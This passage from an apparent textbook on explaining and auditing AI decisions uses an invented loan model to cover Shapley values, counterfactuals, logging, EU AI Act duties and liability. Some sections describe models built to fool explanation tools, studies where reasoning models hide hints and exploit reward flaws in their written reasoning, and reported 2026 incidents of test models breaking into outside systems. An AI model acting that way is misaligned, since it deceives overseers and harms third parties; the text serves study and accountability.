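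A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for the smallest such change. For the loan model, that means finding the record with an estimated risk of 20% or less that is closest to the applicant's. The search needs a measure of closeness that can compare €100 of income with a month of employment. It should also skip changes that nobody can make, such as becoming older.

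Counterfactuals suit applicants best because they require no knowledge of the model and give applicants something to act on. But they can hide an important reason for a decision. If a model penalised women, a rejected woman might learn, correctly, that she would have been approved with €2,000 more in savings, but learn nothing about the discrimination.

Counterfactuals also reveal points close to the cut-off. A dishonest broker who collected enough rejection letters could learn which answers to change. The bank can limit this by suggesting only changes to facts it verifies.

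### A worked Shapley value

Take an applicant who has missed a payment and uses most of their card limit. The formula above gives these estimates:

| Facts included | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Missed payment only | 0.18 |
| High card use only | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.26 |

The two facts together raise the risk by 0.16. How much of that belongs to the missed payment depends on the order in which they are added. Added first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.18, or by 0.08. Added second, it raises it from 0.14 to 0.26, or by 0.12. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

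Missed payment: (0.08 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.10

High card use: (0.04 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.06

The contributions add up to 0.16, as the method requires. The separate effects of the two facts, 0.08 and 0.04, add up to only 0.12, so the facts also reinforce each other. The method splits the remaining 0.04 equally between them.

With *n* features, the calculation averages over every possible order. If *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the model has only the features in set *S*, the value for feature *i* is:

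φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out *i*. Twenty features can form more than a million sets, so software usually samples the sets or exploits the structure of the model.

The risk would fall by 0.12, to 0.14, without the missed payment, and by 0.08, to 0.18, with lower card use. These drops are larger than the corresponding Shapley values of 0.10 and 0.06. Either change would have brought the applicant under the 20% cut-off, which the two Shapley values do not show.

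The numbers also depend on the baseline. If the bank compared this applicant with people who also use most of their card limit, card use would contribute nothing and the missed payment would contribute 0.12. Most models can't run with a field missing, so the software fills it in, often from other people's records. This can produce a 19-year-old with a 20-year credit history, and the explanation then partly reflects the model's output for people who can't exist.

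The values describe only the model. They do not show that paying off a card makes anyone more likely to repay a loan, or that the decision was right. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes work by three German researchers who argue that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular explanation methods cannot tell people whether a decision about them was wrong. For example, of the 6,800 people the bank rejects in an ordinary year, 4,700 would have repaid, and all of them could receive an accurate account of how the model reached its mistaken estimate.

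### Faithfulness to the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model did. For a counterfactual, this is easy to check, because the tester can make the stated change, run the model again and see whether it approves the applicant. For an attribution, the tester can replace the feature that the explanation ranks highest with its baseline value, separately do the same for a low-ranked feature, and check that the first replacement changes the estimate more.

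Another check is to use a model whose reasoning the tester already knows. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) deliberately built discriminatory models that hid their bias. LIME and SHAP both send the model altered records, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these records. The system then applied the biased rule to records that looked real and a harmless rule to those that looked artificial.

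They tried this on three datasets, including one of 1,000 German credit applicants, where the biased rule used only gender. The methods identified gender as the main factor when the rule was undisguised, but when it was disguised they mostly pointed to a decoy, the size of loan repayments relative to income. LIME was easier to deceive than SHAP. An ordinary vendor is unlikely to build such a disguise, but one that wants to hide discrimination can. An auditor should therefore also test real records in matched pairs that differ only in gender, and inspect the code around the model.

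Explanations can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods meant to highlight the parts of an image a network relied on. They replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, erasing what it had learned. Some methods still produced nearly the same highlights, so these could not have been showing what the network had learned. Any vendor can afford to run this test on its own explanation software.

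### Stability and agreement

Two applicants with almost the same records and estimates should receive almost the same reasons, as should an applicant who asks twice. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) found that popular methods could give noticeably different explanations for nearly identical inputs. The tester has to distinguish instability in the explanation method from instability in the model. If a decision tree's estimate jumps at an income of €2,000, the explanations on either side of that point should differ.

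Comparing several explanation methods shows whether the reasons depend on the method. The two-feature example has at least three defensible answers: adding each fact to the baseline gives 0.08 and 0.04, removing each from the full record gives 0.12 and 0.08, and Shapley values average the two results for each fact. With two features, all three methods rank the facts in the same order. With more features, they can disagree about which reason comes first, and the letter an applicant receives would then depend on the software.

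Such disagreements are common in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, more than four in five of whom had encountered them. They then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. When they showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A bank that chooses a method after seeing the results could pick one that leaves out an embarrassing reason, so the specification has to name the method in advance. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because methods that use the same kind of artificial records can make the same mistake.

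### Usefulness to the reader

A faithful explanation may still not help the person who receives it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants predicted apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see its workings. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output but no better at deciding when to follow it. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

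Experts also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used SHAP and an interpretable type of model. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

Neither study involved rejected loan applicants, who have more at stake and usually less training. The vendor should therefore test its letters on ordinary people by having them use the letters for specific tasks, such as finding a planted error in the data or identifying which change would have led to approval. Asking whether they found the letter clear would measure satisfaction, which a fluent but false explanation can also produce. A control group should attempt the same tasks with the bank's old letter.

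### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can give a fluent explanation of its answer, and many models write out their reasoning before they reply. Either text may omit what determined the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Omissions were more common on harder questions. Claude's explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence of a faithful one.

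In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in environments where a flaw let them score points with wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

In another 2025 study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found much lower figures using prompts without planted hints. They asked each question in both directions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse, and looked for models that gave the same answer to both and justified each one. GPT-4o-mini did this for 13% of question pairs, DeepSeek R1 for 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning for 0.04%.

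Chen and colleagues counted omissions in cases where they knew something improper had swayed the model, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted how often one visible kind of contradiction arose on its own. A low rate of contradictions is therefore compatible with frequent omissions. All these models are at least a year old, and a current model's rates may be higher or lower, so a vendor has to measure them on the version it uses.

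A lender should not accept a model's written reasoning as evidence of why the model reached a decision. Reasoning that never mentions nationality does not show that nationality played no part. The tester can run the hint experiment on loan files by changing only the applicant's name or adding a colleague's opinion, and checking whether the explanation mentions the edit wherever the decision changes. If 40 decisions change and ten of the explanations mention the edit, three-quarters omit it.

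The bank can still use a language model to put the reasons into plain language, as long as other software has already determined them. Ordinary code should then check that every figure and reason in the letter matches the record.

### Whether to explain complex models at all

Rudin (2019) rejects much of this effort in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then equal that model and nobody would need the original. An explanation model that matches the original 90% of the time would be wrong for 680 of the invented bank's rejected applicants a year.

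Rudin also denies that complex models are generally more accurate on tables of meaningful data. For example, a rule list for predicting rearrest in Florida, which uses only age, sex and number of previous offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use. In a 2018 competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin's team submitted a readable model that performed about as well as the best opaque ones.

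Readable models also let people find errors that accuracy figures don't reveal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of pneumonia deaths that had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Asthma patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more intensively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Doctors could see the rule and remove it. The readable model was also slightly more accurate than a random forest, an opaque method, with an AUC of 0.858 compared with 0.846.

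The case for explaining complex models is strongest where no readable model can do the job, such as reading a photograph of a payslip. Explanations also help people examine systems already in use, including those they did not build and cannot replace. Where a readable model is available, it may be less accurate, and even a small loss of accuracy can matter at scale. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, compared 41 methods on eight datasets and found that several complex ones predicted default better than logistic regression, the industry's usual choice.

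That benchmark does not refute Rudin, since logistic regression is only one readable model and a better one might have closed the gap. The loan vendor can settle the question for its own data by building both kinds. If the best readable model missed 30 more defaults a year and wrongly rejected 100 more people, the difference would be €220,000 a year at the earlier costs of €4,000 per default and €1,000 per wrongful rejection. The vendor could compare this with the cost of testing explanations and the harm done by false ones.

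In lending, vendors of complex models should have to show a measurable gain over readable ones, because the data are already in tables and the law requires reasons for individual decisions. Using a readable model removes most doubts about whether the explanations match how the model works, though the apartment experiments show that user tests are still needed.

### A specification for the loan model

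Suppose that the vendor measures the gain and keeps its complex model. The thresholds below are invented.

| Element | Requirement for version 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Every rejected applicant, with the decision and without having to ask |
| Content | The data used; the main reasons, in order of weight; a change that would have led to approval; the parts played by the model and by staff; how to correct data or contest the decision |
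| Method | Shapley values against a fixed baseline, the typical approved applicant; counterfactuals limited to facts that the applicant can change and the bank verifies |
| Counterfactual test | Software makes the change and re-runs the model before sending each letter; the model must approve every time |
| Faithfulness test | Resetting the first reason to its baseline lowers the estimate more than resetting any fact the letter omits; at most two failures in 124 random rejections |
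| Stability test | Changing income by €10 leaves the first reason the same, unless the estimate moves by more than one percentage point; at most two failures in 124 |
| Hidden-bias test | The method identifies gender in a test copy built to reject on gender; matched pairs of real records check the released version |
| Usefulness test | Of 200 people given a letter with one wrong fact, at least 80% find it, and significantly more than in a control group with the old letter |
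| Trade secrets | The vendor lists anything withheld, with reasons, ready for an authority or court |
| Owner and re-checks | The head of model validation; repeat all tests after any change to the model, baseline or letter |

As in the broker test, allowing two failures in 124 cases rules out only failure rates above 5%. At that rate, 340 of the 6,800 letters a year would put the wrong reason first, so managers may want a stricter limit. If the search finds no suitable change, the bank should tell the applicant so rather than offer an unrealistic one.

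For the applicant in the worked example, the central part of the letter might be:

"Our scoring model estimated a 26% risk that you would fall more than 90 days behind on this loan within a year. We reject applications above 20%. The main reason was the payment you missed in March. The second was that you are using most of your credit-card limit. With lower card use and no other change, the estimate would have been 18% and we would have approved the loan. If either fact is wrong, you can send us proof and a loan officer will reassess your application."

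The letter leaves out the Shapley values of 0.10 and 0.06 because a reader would probably subtract them from 26% and get the wrong answer. These values belong in the bank's records. The letter also does not imply that a loan officer weighed the original application. The officer who carries out the promised reassessment needs the time and authority to overrule the model.

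## Building in accountability through logs, named responsibilities and liability

In the rejection letter, the bank promises that a loan officer will reassess the application if a fact in it is wrong. The bank can keep that promise only if it still has the record and an officer has the power to change the result. It is more likely to keep the promise if it would be penalized for breaking it.

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a company's board. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a vendor that publishes a detailed system card is transparent but not yet accountable, because the card's readers cannot demand answers. The model cannot be the actor, because it cannot be penalised.

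The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four obstacles to accountability for software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). All four apply to the loan model:

- Many people contribute to a result. The vendor trained the model, a credit bureau supplied the data, the bank chose the product and an officer confirmed the rejection, so each can point to another.
- Developers treat bugs as inevitable, and therefore as nobody's fault.
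- Staff blame the computer ("the system rejected you").
- Software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them.

Nissenbaum and three co-authors returned to these obstacles in 2022 and argued that machine learning makes them worse. For example, developers can present a wrong prediction as an unavoidable statistical error. The invented vendor could tell a wrongly rejected applicant that the model rejects 10% of creditworthy people, which is within the limit. That justifies the model's average performance but does not show that the bank handled this application properly.

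Overcoming these obstacles requires records that show what each party contributed, named people who cannot shift blame to the system, and liability that a disclaimer cannot remove.

### What to record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies which events a system must log only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These systems must record each period of use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who checked it.

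Two draft standards add detail, and a provider will need both. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, from May 2026, is the European draft written for Article 12, and it builds on an international draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one ties it to the Act.

The European draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. If the credit bureau's monthly update fails to arrive, the loan system should log its absence. Other events include changes in inputs, accuracy, security status and data quality.

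To choose which events to log, the provider starts from the hazardous situations in its risk analysis and asks what someone would need to know to investigate each one. It then adds events that could indicate a substantial modification or that the provider and deployer need for monitoring. The provider has to keep reassessing the list. The international draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what matters until the system is running, and requires them to justify their criteria in the technical documentation. They must also specify what happens if logging fails, for example because the memory is full. In that case, the loan system should hold applications, because a decision without a record is hard to contest.

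How much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could cause. CEN's European draft has the provider compare the features of each hazardous situation with a table that sets extra requirements. For example, if a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The harm from a missed cancer is clearly irreversible. Most loan refusals are reversible because the bank can reconsider, but an applicant who lost a house because of a refusal cannot get it back. The vendor should record how it classified refusals and why.

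For Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without showing why the bank rejected a particular person, so the table lists what the bank would need to reconstruct its refusal of the applicant with a 26% estimated risk.

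| Field | Invented entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Application 48213; 14 January 2028, 10:32:07, Central European Time | Which decision this was, and the order of events |
| Versions and settings | Model 4.2, data pipeline 4.2, cut-off 20% | Whether the bank used the system that the vendor tested |
| Inputs as the model received them | Missed payment: yes; high card use: yes | Whether the facts were right |
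| Source of each input | Credit bureau's reply of 14 January | Who supplied a wrong fact |
| Gaps and warnings | None | Whether a fallback rule replaced missing data |
| Output | Estimate 26%; reject | Whether the cut-off was applied correctly |
| Explanation | Contributions 0.10 and 0.06; baseline used; copy of the letter | Whether the letter matched the calculation |
| Staff action | Officer 17 confirmed after 40 seconds and gave no reason | Whether a person really reviewed the case |
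| Conditions | Unemployment 5.4%; no open alarms | Whether the vendor's test results applied |
| Later events | Correction received 2 February; approved 9 February | Whether the applicant got a remedy |

The logged inputs must be the values that reached the model. If the bank stores only the application form, it will miss errors introduced between the form and the model, such as an income converted into the wrong units. The bank should also log approvals, or nobody can compare a rejected applicant with a similar one who got the loan.

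The vendor can test the log by feeding the recorded inputs into the recorded version and checking that it produces the same estimate. As in the missing-income test, 299 random records without a mismatch are enough to support a limit of 1% on the share of records that don't match. Replaying records this way requires the vendor to keep every version that made decisions, including the software that prepared the data.

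### Protecting logs and deciding when to delete them

The bank might be tempted to alter a record after a complaint. It can make alterations detectable by including in each log entry a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and editing the text changes it. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash, so the bank should send the latest one to the vendor each day. Hashes cannot reveal that the system failed to log an event.

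The international draft, as summarised in *AI system logging* (2025) by VDE, the German engineering association, also has organisations decide who may read, write or delete logs. Outsiders may have access only if they can keep the logs secure and confidential and delete them when they no longer need them. If the model runs on the bank's own servers, the vendor may hold no logs, so its contract with the bank should give it the records it needs for monitoring.

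The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is short for lending. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial law requires, so they may have to keep them longer. The dates below assume that the bank is in Germany.

| For the refusal of 14 January 2028 | Date |
|---|---|
| The Act's minimum period for logs ends | July 2028 |
| The bank knows which applicants approved that day defaulted within a year | January 2029 |
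| Germany's ordinary limitation period ends, if the applicant knew the grounds for a claim in 2028 | End of 2031 |

A bank that deleted its logs after six months would lose them before it could compare the logged estimates with what happened. It could also face a lawsuit three years later with no record of the decision. Storing the logs would cost little, since 50,000 applications a year take up half a gigabyte at an assumed 10 kilobytes each.

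The stronger reason to delete logs is privacy. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. A log of every applicant's debts is also a target for thieves. The record of the officer's 40 seconds is personal data about the officer, and the bank could misuse it to push staff to work faster.

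The two duties conflict less than they seem to, because what is "necessary" depends on the purpose, and defending or contesting a decision is a legitimate purpose. The GDPR's right to erasure also has exceptions for legal claims and legal obligations. But the bank must justify each field it keeps and how long it keeps it, and possible future use is not a sufficient reason.

The bank could keep the full record for six months, then delete payslip images and free text that the model did not use. Until the limitation period ends, it could store the rest under code numbers instead of names and keep the list linking the two separately, open only to staff who handle complaints. After that, it would keep only counts, such as rejections by age group and model version. Permanently removing the names after six months would protect applicants better against data theft, but the bank could no longer find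 the record of anyone who complained.

### Naming the people who answer

EN 18286, the only standard with a presumption of conformity so far, expands on Article 17's single line about the responsibilities of management and other staff. According to *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, from Britain's national standards body, BSI, the standard covers management responsibility, staff roles and authorities, resources, competence and communication. The October 2025 draft in iTeh Standards' catalogue also has clauses on suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements.

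The draft defines quality as compliance with the rules that apply, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 includes what customers expect. Under the draft's definition, a model that illegally rejects people is of poor quality even if the bank using it is satisfied. The draft also defines a complaint as any statement that a system breaks the rules or causes harm, so the vendor cannot ignore one just because it came from an applicant rather than a customer. According to slides from a July webinar by BSI (2026), neither ISO 9001 nor the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 provides the compliance strategy that Article 17 requires. A vendor's certificate for either standard is therefore not enough to show that the vendor complies with Article 17.

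The standard leaves each provider to decide who does what. For the loan model, the vendor and bank might agree on the following.

| Situation | Who must act | What they can do without asking | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test result exceeds its limit | Vendor's head of model validation | Stop the release | Vendor's board |
| Unemployment passes 8% | Bank's head of credit risk | Stop automatic rejections | Bank's board and supervisor |
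| An applicant disputes a fact | A named loan officer | Overrule the model | Applicant, then a court or data protection authority |
| Someone suspects a serious incident | Vendor's head of compliance, once the bank has alerted the vendor | File a report | National authority |

The third column matters most because an officer who must review rejections, but needs a manager's consent to reverse one, will take the blame for decisions that somebody else controls. Each role also needs a deputy, because incidents can happen while the person in it is on holiday.

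The Act divides the duties in a similar way. The provider is responsible for the design, the tests and the instructions, while the deployer is responsible for how it uses the system and must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Some deployers, including banks that score consumers' creditworthiness, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. The assessment must cover what they will do if a risk materialises, including their arrangements for internal governance and complaints. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty applies from 2 December 2027, that deployers will have to send the results to the authority, and that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

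This division no longer holds if the bank substantially modifies the system, because anyone who does that to a high-risk system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Suppose the vendor assessed the model with cut-offs between 15% and 25%. The bank can then move its cut-off from 20% to 18% and remain a deployer. If it retrains the model on its own customers, or uses the score to set interest rates, it probably becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The bank's staff may not realise that a small technical change can have this effect, so the vendor should list the permitted changes in the manual and the system should log every change of setting.

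### Four roles for general-purpose models

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice is more specific about internal roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Measure 8.1 has providers allocate four responsibilities. The code suggests who might hold each one:

| Responsibility | Task | Possible holder |
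|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check on them | A chief risk officer who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | Head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

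Banks have long used a similar structure, in which the people who take a risk are separate from those who monitor it and those who audit both. Each risk has an owner, which addresses the problem of many contributors. The separation also means that the board hears about a model's safety from someone other than the head of research, who may be under pressure to release it.

Because titles alone achieve little, Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and includes a checklist for it. Culture is much harder to check, but one useful sign would be a documented case in which the risk officer delayed a release without losing their job.

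A vendor of credit-scoring software does not have to follow the code, and with 20 employees it could not fill four separate posts. It can still make sure nobody approves their own work, for example by paying an outsider to check the head of validation's reports once a year.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, following a written plan. Much of that data comes from deployers. The loan vendor cannot calculate its system's miss rate unless the bank tells it which borrowers defaulted, so the two need to agree on sharing that data before the sale.

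Article 73 requires the provider to report any serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority.

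Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the Commission's AI Office instead. Article 55 requires these reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines for first reports.

| Incident | High-risk system, Article 73 | General-purpose model, code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
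| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These are upper limits, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established that a link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in any way that could affect the search for causes. Engineers tend to want to fix a fault at once, so the incident plan should require someone to save a copy of the system and its logs first.

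The definition fits lending poorly. If a fault made the model reject women more often than equally creditworthy men, the vendor would probably have to report it, because EU law bans sex discrimination in services. But if a faulty data feed led the bank to reject 500 creditworthy people, spread evenly across all groups, the vendor might not have to report it. Nobody would have died, no infrastructure would have failed, and it is doubtful whether having to take a more expensive loan elsewhere counts as serious harm to property.

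An internal register should therefore have a much lower threshold than the law. The code of practice for general-purpose models takes a somewhat similar approach. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Act never mentions near misses, while the code mentions them three times, for instance as a reason to reassess a company's safety framework. For the loan model, the register could include any fault that changed at least ten decisions, even if staff corrected them all in time.

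### The 2026 test incidents

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The disclosures and what followed show how the reporting rules work when a company, a regulator and the public all want to know what happened.

| When | Who informed or asked whom | About what |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI told the public | Its models had breached Hugging Face |
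| Summer | Anthropic told the public | Its model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations |
| October | The AI Office asked both companies | Security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models |
| November | The Commission asked both for more | The number of incidents, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed since, and reports that new models are harder to monitor |
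| December | Both companies had replied | The Commission was assessing the answers |

The first information came from the companies, which chose what to include. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news of the October requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells that report, the AI Office sent the requests because it found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The questions that Uuk lists show that the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been months after the disclosures. In Bovens's terms, the companies had given an account, but a forum with legal powers did not start to question it until October. The AI Office had held those powers only since 2 August.

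On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a formal serious incident report about another event, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki. Hennis doubts that this event met the legal definition, since it involved no death, no infrastructure failure and no obvious breach of fundamental rights. The Commission did not disclose when it received the report or under which article OpenAI filed it, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the event without undue delay. The company's leaders reportedly knew of it for weeks before saying anything publicly.

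OpenAI had good reasons to report even if the law did not require it. It has signed the code, which says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Staying silent about a doubtful case also looks bad if the facts emerge later. But it is odd that an occupied wiki led to a formal report while there is no public record of one for the break-ins. The companies may have filed reports that nobody has announced.

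In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the test incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before its release. The exclusion seems to apply if the models were unreleased and the companies were only testing them.

There are three arguments against applying the exclusion. First, Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Second, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the organisations whose systems the models entered were real, although the companies can answer that they meant to test in isolation. Third, the exclusion ends at release, so it cannot cover tests on a model that is already on the market.

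The argument from Article 55 seems the strongest because it does not depend on what the companies intended or which version they were testing. It also fits a view that Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, where people familiar with the case say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Still, no court has ruled on the argument, Article 2(8) is worded broadly, and a court could read Article 55 as applying only once a model has been released.

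According to Stanciuc, formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. The Act also allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers to the AI Office's requests, so the companies could be fined before anyone settles the wider question. A company that wants to rely on the exemption should be able to prove from its test log which version it tested, whether that version had been released and what the model was allowed to access.

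Uuk summarises a broader criticism from an open letter signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. The October requests support their point, since the AI Office had to ask the companies for basic facts about what their models had done.

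### Liability for damage

Fines go to the state, so people who suffer damage need a claim of their own, and the EU has made one kind of claim easier. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not careless, and they cannot exclude this liability by contract. These rules largely remove Nissenbaum's fourth obstacle for the damage the directive covers.

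A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Proving this is very hard when only the manufacturer knows how the AI system works, so the directive helps claimants in two ways.

It allows courts to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds if the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

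It also requires courts to presume a defect, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under the directive's recitals, leaving out a legally required logging function counts as a breach of safety rules. A provider that omits the logs required by Article 12 could therefore have to prove in court that its product was not defective, without the records that would help.

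Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer, much as they become the provider under the AI Act.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only people can claim, not companies.

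| Invented or real case | Covered? | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is injured because a braking system fails to detect them | Yes | National negligence law |
| A faulty AI assistant deletes someone's private photos | Yes, as destroyed data | Contract law |
| The loan model wrongly rejects an applicant, who pays €600 more elsewhere | No, the loss is purely financial | The GDPR, if the bank broke it; national law |
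| The loan model rejects women more often | No | Equality law |
| An AI model breaks into a company's systems during a test | No, the victim is a company | National negligence law |

The loan applicant is thus in a weak position, although the AI Act classifies lending as high-risk. A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, which can cover financial loss and discrimination. It would have allowed courts to order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, to presume that a party's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

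Critics had argued that the proposal would add legal uncertainty on top of the AI Act and the new product rules. Without the proposal, an applicant who wants €600 back has to prove fault under the applicable national law, usually without the vendor's test reports. The most useful evidence is likely to be the bank's record of the decision, which the applicant can request under the GDPR for as long as the bank keeps it.

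## Planning and carrying out an audit

Courts and authorities usually see an AI system's records only after someone has complained. An auditor can examine the same records earlier, while the vendor can still fix any problems. An auditor could investigate quite different questions about the same loan model, so the auditor and the client first have to agree on what the audit will cover.

| Subject | Question for the loan model | Main evidence | What the auditor can miss |
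|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's processes | Does the vendor set limits before testing, and can someone stop a release? | Procedures, minutes, interviews, samples of records | A model that fails although everyone followed the procedure |
| The technical system | Does version 4.2 keep its error rates within their limits? | Tests of the model, its data and its code | What the bank's staff do with the score |
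| Effects in use | Who loses access to affordable credit, and does the bank correct its mistakes? | Decisions, complaints and outcomes for each group | The cause of a problem, and faults that have not yet done harm |

A good result on one audit subject is weak evidence about the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system or company by a part examined in isolation. An auditor might test a vendor's best-known model and miss a riskier version built for one customer, or test settings that the customer has since changed. Parts that work well separately can also fail in combination, as when the vendor relies on loan officers to catch the model's mistakes while the officers assume that the model is right.

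The choice of auditor also affects the audit's access and independence. Internal auditors are employees who did not build the system. They can see training data and unfinished versions, and can object to a bad design before release, but they judge their own employer. Contracted auditors, such as notified bodies, are outsiders hired by the vendor or a customer. They are further removed from the developers but may see only what the contract allows. Regulators can demand records by law and do not depend on the company for income, but they often get involved late and cannot examine every system on the market.

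### What a management certificate covers

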